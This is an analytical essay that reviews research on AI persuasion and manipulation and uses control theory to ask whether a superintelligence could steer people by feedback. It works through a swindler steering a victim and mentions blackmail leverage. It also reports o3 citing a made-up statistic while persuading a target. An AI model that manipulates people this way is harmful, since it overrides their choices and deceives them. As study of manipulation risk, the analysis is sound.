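Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families from the study behind the Fragile Families Challenge to find out why its predictions had failed (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*). The researchers divide prediction error into two parts. Learning error arises when a model misjudges the average outcome among people who look identical in the data. Irreducible error comes from the spread of outcomes among those people, and no model can remove it without different data.

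A girl called Hennessey in the study said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option. The two fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. The best model predicted a grade average of 2.71 out of 4, but hers was 1.25. A boy called Charles usually did well at his online school, but in the term when his grades were measured he attended from the basement and often played video games. The model predicted 3.15 and he got 1.75. A better questionnaire might have revealed Hennessey's conflict with her mother at age nine, but no questionnaire at that age could have recorded that Charles would be attending school from the basement six years later.

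A more intelligent model could reduce learning error, and an AI with years of someone's private messages could fill in much of the missing data. Neither would reveal events that occur after the manipulator sends a message, or remove any real randomness in how a person chooses (or chaos that has the same effect). Nobody knows how much of the remaining error comes from such randomness or chaos, because with incomplete data their effects look the same as those of unmeasured causes.

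## Does knowing more about a person make persuasion work better?

If poor prediction is what holds manipulators back, a persuader who learns more about its target should succeed much more often. Researchers can test this by telling some persuaders about their targets and leaving others to find out for themselves. The most direct test comes from Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. ("Theory of mind" is the psychologists' term for understanding what other people believe and want.)

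### A target that responds only to the right facts

In the game that Moore and colleagues designed, a persuader exchanges typed messages with a target and has to get the target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. When the subject is AI policy, each proposal raises, lowers or has no effect on three things: the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of these things, and prefers whichever proposal looks best on the facts it has. The persuader knows all nine facts about the proposals' effects, while the target is missing four.

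Neither silence nor complete openness works. Suppose the persuader wants proposal A. The target starts out preferring C, and would prefer B if it knew everything. It chooses A only if it learns two of the missing facts without learning the other two. If a persuader reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, the chance of winning is:

(7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts. The factor in square brackets is the chance of having revealed both helpful facts, given that neither harmful one has come up. The product is highest when n is six, at about 7.5%.

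In some games the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in others they had to ask or guess. The target in the first experiment was a program that followed the rules exactly. It answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and ignored rhetoric. A persuader who could see its knowledge and values could therefore predict exactly how it would respond to any fact.

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, succeeded in 65% of games when it was shown the target's knowledge and values, but in only 6%, no better than chance, when they were hidden. Human persuaders succeeded in 22% of games when the information was shown and 29% when it was hidden. When it was hidden, people asked more questions than o3 did (6.1 per game against 4.7) and revealed facts less often (2.5 times against 5.3). In one game, o3 kept praising a proposal because it would speed up development and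 raise public trust, before finding out that the target disliked both. An earlier paper on the same game, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, reports a similar pattern for OpenAI's o1, which did worse than humans when it had to infer what the target believed and wanted, and better than them when it had little to infer.

Moore and colleagues suggest that a persuader has to find out about the target and then calculate which facts will change its choice. Many of the human persuaders struggled with the calculation, so information about the target didn't help them. o3 was good at the calculation but bad at finding out about the target, which people did better.

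### Real people as targets

Moore and colleagues then replaced the program with human participants. In the second experiment, participants played the target with values the researchers assigned, and could earn a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fitted those values. In the third, participants kept their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey before the game. The table shows how often the persuader succeeded.

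| Target | o3, information hidden | o3, information shown | Humans, information hidden | Humans, information shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

When people played assigned roles, o3 did not do significantly better when it could see their knowledge and values. The information may still have helped, because the sample was small (43 games with it hidden and 35 with it shown). A rough calculation, which ignores that some participants played several games, puts the true effect between a 7 percentage point drop in success and a 36 point rise. The clearer result is that, without the information, o3 succeeded 51% of the time against people, compared with 6% against the program.

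One reason is that people tell a persuader things without being asked. When the information was hidden, o3 asked these targets about their knowledge or values only 0.4 times per game. In a game about school lunches, one target objected that proposal A would help animals and also keep student choice high. The objection revealed what o3 had to argue against, and o3 replied that larger menus lead children to throw away up to a fifth of their trays. That figure wasn't among the game's facts. The target eventually chose B.

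However, talkative targets explain only part of o3's success. Moore and colleagues calculated what the program would have done after receiving the same facts as the human targets, and found that o3 would have persuaded it in only 2% of the games with hidden information. Some of this gap arises because the program kept its earlier preference whenever two proposals tied, while a person might give way. Some of it probably comes from rhetoric, which had no effect on the program. Judged by the values they were playing, people never made a worse choice than the program would have made on the same facts in any game in this experiment, and in 19% of games they made a better one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that o3 can steer people without knowing much about them than that it can get them to act against their interests.

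In the third experiment, the benefit of knowing more about the target depended on which games were counted. Moore and colleagues discarded every game in which the target's first choice, made before the conversation, didn't match the survey answers, which removed 125 of o3's 166 completed games. In the games that remained, o3's success rose from 43% without the information to 94% with it (17 of 18 games). When they put the discarded games back, the information no longer made a significant difference to o3, and the apparent benefit to human persuaders nearly vanished.

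These exclusions made sense for testing whether persuaders could use correct information, but they make the 94% a poor guide to what a real manipulator could expect. In the remaining games, the survey had correctly predicted the target's first choice, so the persuader's information was probably more accurate than usual. A swindler with files on a hundred retired teachers can't set aside the inaccurate ones, because she doesn't know which they are.

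### A test with newer models

o3 is no longer a recent model, and its failure to find out about its target may not apply to its successors. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested six models, including GPT-5, on a related skill. The models had to give simulated characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects around, without talking anyone into anything. For example, a model might have to make Liam believe that Ava was in the break room, or make one character hold a false belief about what another believed. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants, though its performance depended more on the setting, such as a hospital or a wedding, than theirs did.

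Slater and colleagues also compared how well models create beliefs with how well they answer questions about them. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of creating a set of false beliefs were about an eighth of the odds of answering every question about a similar set correctly. A model can therefore be good at predicting what someone will believe and much worse at making them believe it, although GPT-5 showed no clear difference between the two tasks.

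The simulated characters were as predictable as the program in the first MindGames experiment. They acted only on the model's instructions, and their beliefs followed by fixed rules from what they had witnessed. They had no hidden values to discover, so GPT-5's success resembles o3's success when the information was shown. It isn't evidence that GPT-5 would find out what it needed from a person who revealed little.

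### Personalised and generic messages

Researchers have also tested whether personal data help a model change people's real opinions. They usually give the model facts about a participant, such as age and political party, and compare the resulting messages with generic ones. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one of the studies it reviewed had explicitly used personalisation.

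*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) appeared for over a year to show that personal data made GPT-4 a better debater. In the study, 900 Americans each had a short online debate with either another person or GPT-4, on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Some opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that participants would come to agree more with their opponent were 81% higher when they debated GPT-4 with this information than when they debated a human without it. Compared with the same human baseline, the odds were 22% higher for GPT-4 without the information and 16% lower for humans with it, but either of these differences could easily be due to chance.

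These figures compare each kind of opponent with the human baseline, so they don't directly show how much the personal data helped GPT-4. The original article reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the data than without, but an *Author Correction* by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew this claim because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that personal data raised the odds by 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from −3% to +128%. The trial was too small to show whether personal data helped GPT-4 a lot or not at all.

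Studies of written messages have also had mixed results. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that GPT-4's political messages changed people's views, but that messages tailored to the reader were no more persuasive than generic ones. Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader, or different facts, didn't change this. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages on controversial American issues were not clearly better than a generic one.

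*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) cites 2024 work by Matz and colleagues, who found that people saw personalised content as more persuasive. But a message that seems persuasive may not change what anyone thinks or does. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI's emotional language and apparent personality affected how much people trusted it but did not consistently affect how much they gave to charity.

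The largest trial, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*), found a real but very small benefit from using personal data. The researchers tested three ways of doing this as language models discussed political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. The simplest was to tell the model the participant's starting opinion and their own explanation of it. The second was to train the model on earlier conversations labelled with participants' opinions and nine further facts about them, such as age, gender and party. The third was to have another model use the same kinds of data to pick the most promising of several possible replies at each turn.

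Taken together, these methods moved people an extra 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than 1 point. The average conversation in the study moved people 9.4 points, about twenty times as much. Changing the models' training or instructions had considerably larger effects than using personal data.

### When knowledge pays

These results are easier to reconcile if we ask when knowledge about a person can help at all. It helps only if different people respond best to different messages. If one message works best on everybody, a persuader can send it to everybody and needs no personal data. The most that perfect knowledge can add is:

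average effect of the best message for each person − average effect of the best single message

Suppose a message about cost moves half the population by 12 points and the rest by 6, while a message about fairness does the reverse. Sending either message to everyone moves people by 9 points on average. A persuader who knew which message suited each person would move them by 12, a gain of 3 points. A persuader who guessed right 70% of the time would move them by 10.2 on average (0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 6), a gain of only 1.2 points. If the cost message moved everyone by 12 and the fairness message moved everyone by 6, the best choice would be to send everyone the cost message, and knowing more about each person wouldn't improve the result.

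MindGames is an extreme example of targets responding to different messages. Moore and colleagues varied the values and knowledge of the program that played the target from game to game, so the facts that won one game could lose the next. No generic message could work, and o3 did 59 points better when it knew the target. Political opinions may be closer to the case in which one message suits nearly everyone. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest, as one explanation for their result, that the best argument for a policy may rest on things that most people find convincing, whatever their age or party.

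Their second explanation is that GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups believe, and so tailored its messages to the wrong beliefs. This fits the finding that "digital twins" with detailed personal data were still poor at telling one individual from another on new questions. Misjudging someone can also be worse than knowing nothing about them. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, charity appeals written for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. Correctly personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of its two studies. In the example above, the wrong message moves a reader by 6 points, while a generic message would have moved people by 9 on average. A manipulator with unreliable data about a person may therefore do better to use a generic message.

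In a conversation, the persuader also learns about the person as it goes. The conversations that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied lasted seven turns on average, and someone arguing about immigration will often reveal within a turn or two what worries them about it. The generic model in this trial was therefore generic only at the start. The trial measured how much a persuader gains from having information in advance, beyond what the person reveals in the conversation. That gain can be small even if knowing about the person is very useful. This can't explain the weak results for written messages, though, because there the persuader gets no replies to learn from.

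### Does this limit a superintelligence?

Current systems use personal data weakly, but that doesn't show that a superintelligence would too. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) expected future models or methods to find advantages that their own trial had not, and described their result as a possible lower bound "rather than a high-water mark". Salvi and colleagues likewise expected personality traits and moral values to help a model more than the six basic facts they had supplied.

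The formula above helps explain why they could be right. The trials compare only messages that today's models can write. A far more capable persuader might find a message for each person that would move that person a great deal and hardly anyone else. The best message for each person would then work much better than the best single message for everyone, and personal knowledge would add much more than 0.43 points.

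We also learn little from the trials about the knowledge that a manipulator might want most. The models received facts that might help them choose an argument, such as a participant's age or political party, but not that he was deep in debt, had recently lost his wife or was hiding an affair. A blackmailer who knows about the affair doesn't need to know which arguments the man finds convincing. Such a fact can give a manipulator a lot of power over a person without making most of that person's behaviour easier to predict.

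This is a good reason not to treat the trials as a limit, but it isn't evidence that a decisive message exists for every person. It also raises a problem for the view that a superintelligence could steer everyone. If the AI's advantage came from messages that work on only one person, it would have to find the right message for each target, and would depend more on accurate knowledge of that target than present persuaders do. The objection that people are unpredictable would then matter more, unless the AI could learn what it needed during the conversation.

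Current persuaders succeed with little personal knowledge partly because the tests are undemanding. A model can score well by winning over the people who are easiest to persuade, since it only has to move opinions a few points on average or get about half of its targets to switch between proposals in which they have little at stake. The strong steering claim also covers people whom a generic message doesn't move, and the trials are much less informative about them. Salvi and colleagues found no significant advantage for personalised GPT-4 over human debaters on the topics people felt most strongly about, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one. If the retired teacher distrusts all investment funds, an argument that works on most retired teachers may be useless on him, and the swindler will have to learn from him what might work.

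## How can feedback steer something that cannot be predicted?

A swindler who can't predict which argument will work on the retired teacher can still try one, see how he reacts, and choose her next remark accordingly. Control theory shows how much she must know for this to succeed, and a model with one variable gives most of the answer.

### Correcting by trial

Let x be the teacher's willingness to put money into the fund, and suppose he will sign once x is 10 units higher than it is today. (Nobody measures willingness in units, but the arithmetic would be the same for the temperature of a room.) At each step the swindler makes a push of size u, such as a compliment or a reassuring figure, and it moves him by b times u. The number b is the gain. It is positive if he moves the way she pushes and negative if he moves the other way. Everything else that happens to him, such as a bad night's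 sleep, adds a random shock w:

new x = x + bu + w

Suppose she works in open loop and believes b is 1. She plans one push of 10 units. If b is really 0.4, he moves 4 units and ends up 6 units short of the target.

With feedback, she looks at the remaining distance e before each push and pushes in proportion to it, so that u = ke. The push shortens the distance by b × ke, which gives:

new e = (1 − kb)e − w

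Without shocks, each step multiplies the distance by (1 − kb). The distance shrinks if this factor is between −1 and 1, so kb must be between 0 and 2. If k is 0.5 and b is 0.4, the factor is 0.8. The distance then falls from 10 to about 1.1 after ten steps (10 × 0.8^10) and to about 0.1 after twenty, even though she never learns the value of b.

The table shows what happens with other gains if she believes throughout that b is 1 and uses k = 0.5.

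| True gain b | Distance left after one planned push | After 10 steps of feedback | After 20 steps of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | under 0.001 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.04 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 20 (too far) | 0.01 | under 0.001 |
| 5 | 40 (too far) | 577 | over 33,000 |
| −0.4 | 14 | 62 | 383 |

Any gain between 0 and 4 eventually brings him to the target, so she can be badly wrong about its size. If the gain is much smaller than she thinks, he takes longer to get there. If it is more than four times what she thinks, each correction overshoots by more than the last, though she could avoid this by choosing a smaller k. If the gain is negative, no positive k helps, because every push drives him further away and she responds by pushing harder.

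### Two kinds of unpredictability

Shocks keep coming, so the distance never settles at exactly zero. Let V be its variance in the long run (its average squared size) and s² the variance of a single shock. Each step multiplies the existing variance by (1 − kb)² and adds s². In the long run these effects balance:

V = (1 − kb)²V + s², so V = s² ÷ [kb(2 − kb)]

If shocks have a standard deviation of 1 unit and kb is 0.2, V is about 2.8, so the teacher typically ends up about 1.7 units from the target. He stays about that close for as long as she keeps correcting. Without feedback, the shocks would pile up, typically carrying him 4.5 units off course after 20 steps and 10 after 100.

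The smallest possible V is s², when kb is exactly 1. Knowing the gain perfectly would therefore reduce the typical miss from 1.7 units to 1. To do better than that, she would have to forecast the shocks, because feedback can't correct a shock before it happens. Better prediction would bring her closer to the target in this example, but feedback already gets her close.

Unpredictable shocks are therefore a weak defence, and he is better protected if his response to her pushes is unpredictable. Suppose the gain is 0.4 on a random 80% of steps and −0.4 on the rest. The factor then averages 0.88 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.2), and the average distance after ten steps is 2.8 instead of 1.1. If the gain is negative as often as positive, the factor averages 1, and on average she makes no progress. One commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* suggested that agents could protect themselves by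 basing decisions on randomness that a manipulator can't influence. In this model, that works if the randomness determines how they respond to pressure, but not if it only adds shocks.

A swindler who starts by pushing in the wrong direction can also discover her mistake. If the gain is either 0.4 or −0.4, a push of 5 units moves the teacher 2 units one way or the other. Assuming the shocks follow a bell curve, she will judge the direction correctly after one try about 98% of the time with shocks of 1 unit, but only 69% of the time with shocks of 4 units. With the larger shocks, she would need 16 tries to reach 98%. She has to make these tries on the teacher, who may notice.

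### Controlling chaos

Unlike small disturbances in a chaotic system, the shocks in this model don't grow. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed that small, well-timed corrections can still hold a chaotic system to a regular pattern.

Their method relies on unstable periodic orbits, which are repeating patterns of motion. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many of them. The system would follow one forever if nothing disturbed it, but any deviation grows, just as a pencil balanced on its point falls at the slightest touch. Left alone, the system wanders close to one orbit, follows it for a while and drifts off again.

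The controller records some measurable quantity over time, finds several of these orbits in the record, and chooses one. It then measures how deviations near that orbit grow or shrink, and how the orbit shifts when one adjustable setting changes slightly. It waits until the system comes close to the chosen orbit on its own, then changes the setting slightly, just enough to put the system on a path back to the orbit. It corrects the setting again each time the system comes round.

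Controlling the system requires knowing how it responds to adjustments in one small region around a chosen point. It doesn't require the system's governing equations or a forecast of when the system will next come close to that point. Ott and colleagues tested this kind of control on the Hénon map, a simple pair of equations that produces chaos. When they added random noise, the system stayed near the chosen point over 1,500 steps, apart from occasional bursts away from it. Later that year, physicists used the method on a real chaotic system, switching it between two orbits at will.

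This is good evidence that a system can be steered without being predictable far ahead, but the method has limits that matter for people. Ott and colleagues stabilised patterns that the system already visited and did not try to create very different ones. By analogy, small pushes might keep the teacher in an enthusiastic mood he sometimes falls into anyway, but we can't infer that they would produce an enthusiasm he never feels. The controller may also have to wait a long time for the system to come close to the desired pattern, and the average wait is longer if only smaller corrections are allowed. The Hénon map also has only two variables. Ott and colleagues expected similar methods to work for systems with many more, but that is far from showing that anybody's opinions behave this way.

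Chaos can make a system easier to control. Ott and colleagues point out that small adjustments barely change a system that already follows a stable cycle, but they can steer a chaotic system into one of many different orbits. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) used this sensitivity to small changes to direct certain simple chaotic systems quickly to a chosen state, even with noise. If people are similar, a person with fixed habits may be easier to predict than a volatile person but harder to influence with small pushes.

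### Why slow feedback needs some prediction

Controlling an unstable system also requires more accurate local knowledge. Suppose a deviation grows by a factor g between one observation and the next if the controller does nothing. With feedback, the factor becomes g − kb, so the deviation shrinks only if kb lies between g − 1 and g + 1. The controller must now know roughly how hard to push, as well as in which direction.

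A controller that measures less often has to predict the effects of its pushes more accurately. If deviations double at every step and the controller measures at every step, g is 2 and kb must lie between 1 and 3, so the actual response can be up to 50% stronger or weaker than predicted. If it measures only every third step, g is 8, kb must lie between 7 and 9, and the permitted error falls to 12.5%. If it measures only every tenth step, the permitted error is about 0.1%.

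Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, dealt with systems that move about as fast as the controller can respond, or faster. They calculated each correction one or more cycles before applying it, which requires a short forecast.

This calculation largely rules out controlling chaos in the brain by talking. Where chaos between neurons ruins detailed forecasts in under a second, a remark that takes five seconds to say comes far too late to correct anything at that level. The argument for feedback therefore depends on things that change more slowly, such as a person's trust in an adviser or intention to invest. It holds only if these are steady enough for the effect of one remark to be a useful guide to the next.

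### Does control need a model after all?

The main theoretical objection is that a controller can't succeed without a model of what it controls. Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove this in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. If they were right in the ordinary sense of "model", the swindler would need to understand the teacher in detail, and the limits on predicting the teacher would matter again.

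Conant and Ashby proved something narrower. In their setup, a system is in some state S, the regulator gives a response R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. They call a regulator successful if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and is zero if the outcome is always the same. Their theorem is that the simplest successful regulator always gives the same response to the same state, so R = h(S) for some rule h. They call such a regulator a model of the system because its responses are the system's states "seen through a mapping".

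*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* illustrates the proof with a system that has three equally likely states. In two of them, the regulator's response leads to outcome 1. In the third, the regulator tosses a coin between a response that leads to outcome 1 and one that leads to outcome 3. Outcome 1 therefore occurs five times in six, and the entropy of the outcomes is about 0.65 bits. Always choosing the response that leads to outcome 1 would reduce the entropy to zero. A regulator that minimizes entropy therefore never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes in the same state. It might still toss a coin between two responses with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby consider this unnecessary complexity, and removing it leaves one response per state.

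Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that making a model usually means reconstructing how a system is arranged from partial information. The proof instead assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, and a device that merely copied the state would count as a model of it. Conant and Ashby concede that some equally successful regulators are not models, though they consider those unnecessarily complex. "Good" is also misleading, because low entropy means only that the outcome is consistent. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F (177°C).

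It is also unclear how much the theorem has to do with feedback. Conant and Ashby thought that it covered feedback too, but Wentworth considers its content trivial in that case. Conant and Ashby's example of regulation is a hunter who shoots at a flying pheasant and can't correct the shot after firing it. They did discuss feedback, but called it a "primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation" because some variation always remains. In their example, a cow uses feedback when a centre in its brain generates heat after its blood has cooled, whereas nerves in its skin detect cold air and start the response before the blood cools. The formula for V also shows that feedback leaves some variation, but a manipulator can tolerate this if getting close to the target is good enough.

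*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that covers every regulator, including those that use feedback. It calls an agent a good regulator if, from some starting point, the agent and its surroundings will stay within an acceptable range of states forever. An observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently, but the beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop qualifies if we attribute to it the single, unchanging belief that everything is within the acceptable range. A detective who rules out suspects as evidence comes in has a model in a much richer sense, but the theorem applies to both, so we can't use it to determine how much a manipulator has to know.

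*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a paper on consciousness, accepts the stronger claim that regulation requires an internal model, and adds that a thermostat contains one "in the relevant sense". If a model as simple as a thermostat's is enough, the requirement hardly limits a manipulator.

### A model of what?

The internal model principle is often confused with Conant and Ashby's theorem but is better supported. In *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (1975), Francis and Wonham showed that a controller that must keep working when the system's properties change slightly needs both feedback and a model of the outside signals it has to follow or resist. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) contrasts Conant and Ashby's theorem, which yields a rule from states to responses, with the internal model principle, which requires the controller to contain a copy of the process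 that generates the outside signals.

Suppose the daughter's doubts about the fund pull the teacher back by 0.5 units at every step. With b = 0.4 and k = 0.5, the swindler's pushes balance this pull when 0.2e = 0.5, so the teacher gets stuck 2.5 units short of the target. A larger k would narrow the gap but increase the risk of overshooting. The swindler can instead add an extra push that grows slightly at each step while the teacher is short of the target. If it grows slowly enough not to cause swings, it levels off only when the gap is gone. It is then 1.25 units per step, which exactly cancels the pull (0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5). Engineers call this an integrator. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) gives it as a familiar example of an internal model. It models a constant influence by supplying a constant push. If the daughter came only on Sundays, the swindler would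 need a model that matched this weekly rhythm.

The principle therefore requires a model of influences on the teacher, but only for perfect control. Wonham explains that feedback alone can reduce the remaining error but not remove it. Prediction alone is also not enough to keep control perfect when the system changes, because the principle then requires feedback as well as a model.

*General agents contain world models* shows that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. According to *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), the original proof gives a bound on the error in the model recovered from such an agent. The bound is proportional to 1/√n, where n measures how many steps of planning the agent's goals require, so goals that are four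 times as deep halve it. Wentworth reached a related conclusion about regulators that must store information now for use in many possible tasks later. If such a regulator stores as little as possible, it has to keep exactly what it has learned about the state of the system.

These results suggest that an AI able to steer people towards almost any goal would have to know a great deal about how they respond. A swindler who wants one signature could manage with much less. But the model in the first result covers only what tends to happen next after each action. If people behave partly at random, such a model gives accurate probabilities for the next response, but it doesn't predict which response will occur or what the person will do twenty steps later.

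### What would a conversation have to supply?

To steer a system by feedback, a controller must be able to observe the system's state, influence it strongly enough, push it in the right direction, and respond quickly enough. It also needs enough time to make corrections, and must avoid errors that can't be reversed. A conversation meets some of these conditions much better than others.

The swindler can correct only a distance that she can see. A commenter on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* described a robot that estimates its position by counting the turns of its wheels. The robot steers by that estimate, so if its wheels slip, it ends up in the wrong place. A persuader who mistakes politeness for agreement has the same problem. Random misreadings do little harm if she makes small corrections, since only a ninth of their variance reaches the teacher's position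 when kb is 0.2. A constant bias does more harm, because if the teacher always sounds 3 units keener than he is, she will leave him 3 units short of her target. Conversation therefore reveals people's views reasonably well if they volunteer their objections, but poorly if they keep quiet or lie.

Leverage is harder to judge. Feedback helps the swindler choose her pushes but doesn't make them stronger. If her strongest push moves the teacher 1 unit per step while his friends pull him back by 1.5, he will drift away however well she reads him. Her words may give her plenty of leverage over which fund he chooses but none over whether he harms his daughter. We can't work out from control theory how much leverage words have over a particular act, so we have to measure it.

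The right direction is usually easier to find. Most people know that compliments tend to please and insults tend to offend, and the reply often shows when a remark has had the wrong effect. However, the right direction can change during a conversation. A person who feels pressured may move the opposite way to restore his sense of freedom. Psychologists call this reactance. A swindler who responds to it by pushing harder will drive the person further away.

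Conversation provides feedback fast enough for some purposes, since a reply normally comes within seconds and trust in an investment adviser probably changes more slowly than that. Feedback is much slower between conversations. The teacher may think about the offer overnight or ask a friend about it, and the swindler learns the result only when they next speak.

The time needed depends mostly on the gain. Removing 99% of the distance takes about 21 steps if kb is 0.2, but about 228 if it is 0.02. A single evening might be long enough for 21 steps but probably not for 228. Months of daily messages could be enough for either. This favours the weak claim about manipulation over the strong steering claim, which is that nearly any act can be brought about within a short time.

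Conversation meets the last condition least well. The theorem about general agents assumes that every state can eventually be reached from every other, and the calculations in this section assume that there is always another step. But the teacher can hang up and block the swindler's number, and then the swindler can't correct anything. Success can also be irreversible, once the teacher has transferred the money. His trust moves up and down from one remark to the next, so the result may depend on whether it rises far enough for him to sign before it falls far enough for him to hang up.

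## Has feedback steered people's choices in the laboratory?

A laboratory task can provide conditions for steering by feedback that a conversation provides only in part. In one such task, a player makes 100 choices between two options and learns after each choice whether it earned a one-cent reward. A hidden algorithm is designed to make the player favour one option, the target. Before each choice, it assigns a reward to the target, the other option, both or neither. Players collect a reward only if they choose an option that carries one, and they never learn whether the other option carried one too.

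In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) set up an academic competition to steer a player towards one of two options by assigning rewards to them. Each option had to be assigned exactly 25 rewards, so entrants couldn't reward every choice of the target and never the other option. They could influence the player only through the timing of the rewards. Dan and Loewenstein compare this to organising a weekly seminar with guest lecturers, where the organiser knows which lectures are interesting and spreads them out so that students keep coming. Entrants could either fix the timing in advance (open loop), choosing from about 6 × 10^46 possible schedules, or submit an algorithm that adapted to the player's choices (closed loop).

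Dan and Loewenstein first tried both kinds on a simulated player that followed Q-learning, a standard model in which a learner estimates how much reward each option gives and mostly chooses the better one. The player chose the target 55% of the time when all the target's rewards came at the beginning and all the other option's rewards came at the end. The best fixed schedule they found reached 64%, and an adaptive algorithm reached 70%. But when they designed the schedules for a different model of how people choose, the fixed one reached only 53% with the same player and the adaptive one 52%. The adaptive algorithm still received every choice as feedback, but this didn't help when its design was based on the wrong model of how the player responds to rewards.

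### An adversary trained on other people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built an adaptive algorithm to use on real people. They trained a small neural network to predict the choices of 484 people who had already played the task with no adversary. They trained a second network, the adversary, to steer the first by trial and error, because training it directly on people would have taken far too many games.

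Finally, they tested the adversary on 157 new players. As each person played, the first network used their choices to estimate how likely they were to choose the target next, and the adversary used this estimate to time the rewards. The new players chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the network the adversary had trained on.

The adversary's main tactic was to use up the other option's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that option. At first, it rewarded the target repeatedly. Once the player had settled on the target, it assigned rewards to the other option and rewarded the target less often, saving those rewards for later. If the player strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated players tended to try the other option, get nothing, and go straight back to the target. The adversary learned to put a reward on the other option just after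 they had left it.

All this requires prediction, but only of the probability of the next choice. The adversary had no forecast of the full sequence of 100 choices. It also started with no information about a new player, although it had a good deal of information about players in general. That general information was essential. When Dezfouli and colleagues ran the adversary trained on human data against a simulated Q-learner, the Q-learner chose the target only 55.2% of the time. An adversary trained on Q-learners did little better against the model of human players, at 58.1%.

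### A rule of thumb that did as well

The competition's organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people, each of whom played against a single algorithm. The winner of the adaptive track had no quantitative model of the player. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe its three premises in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*: people find it rewarding to discover a regular pattern and keep it going, they find it unpleasant when the pattern breaks, and they test their hunches by looking for confirmation. A player who thinks the target is about to give a reward will therefore choose it to check.

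The team got the idea while trying out fixed schedules on themselves and their colleagues. According to *Behind RaCaS*, their own account of the work, people kept remarking, "I think I've figured out the logic." Their rule, RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick), rewarded players in a pattern they could try to figure out. Over the first 11 choices, it rewarded every second choice of the target. The interval then grew in stages until only every fifth choice was rewarded, and shortened again towards the end. Choosing the other option interrupted the pattern, which resumed only after the player had gone back to the target. After ten unrewarded choices in a row, the rule made rewards easier to get. It assigned rewards to the other option only when the target was also due for a reward, or in the last few trials, when it had to use up any that remained.

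Two nearly identical versions of RaCaS got players to choose the target 70.4% and 69.2% of the time (69.8% combined), more than any other entry. This doesn't prove that people are drawn to patterns as such. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say they can't tell whether RaCaS worked because players liked being able to predict the rewards, felt in control, or wanted to avoid uncertainty. RaCaS also hid rewards, as the neural network had. The averages they report imply that players found roughly 19 of the target's 25 rewards but only six or seven of the other option's. Players were therefore rewarded about 27% of the time when they chose the target and about 21% when they chose the other option, which gave them some reason to prefer the target.

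### Does a better model help?

The competition's organisers, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), drew a different lesson from it. In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, they conclude that quantitative models shaped behaviour more successfully than psychological principles. *Beyond intuition* (2025), Hebrew University's press release about the paper, says the best schedule came from a model called CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia, and Exploration), which combines several tendencies in how people choose. Plonsky designed the model with Ido Erev.

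This conclusion fits the fixed schedules better than the adaptive ones. RaCaS beat the best fixed schedule by about five percentage points, so that schedule reached about 65%. Even among fixed schedules, the sources disagree about the model's advantage. The press release says the CATIE schedule significantly outperformed those based on intuition, while *Behind RaCaS* reports that the team's own intuitive schedule reached about 64% and did not differ significantly from the winner.

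| Who was choosing | Algorithm | Feedback? | Choices of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
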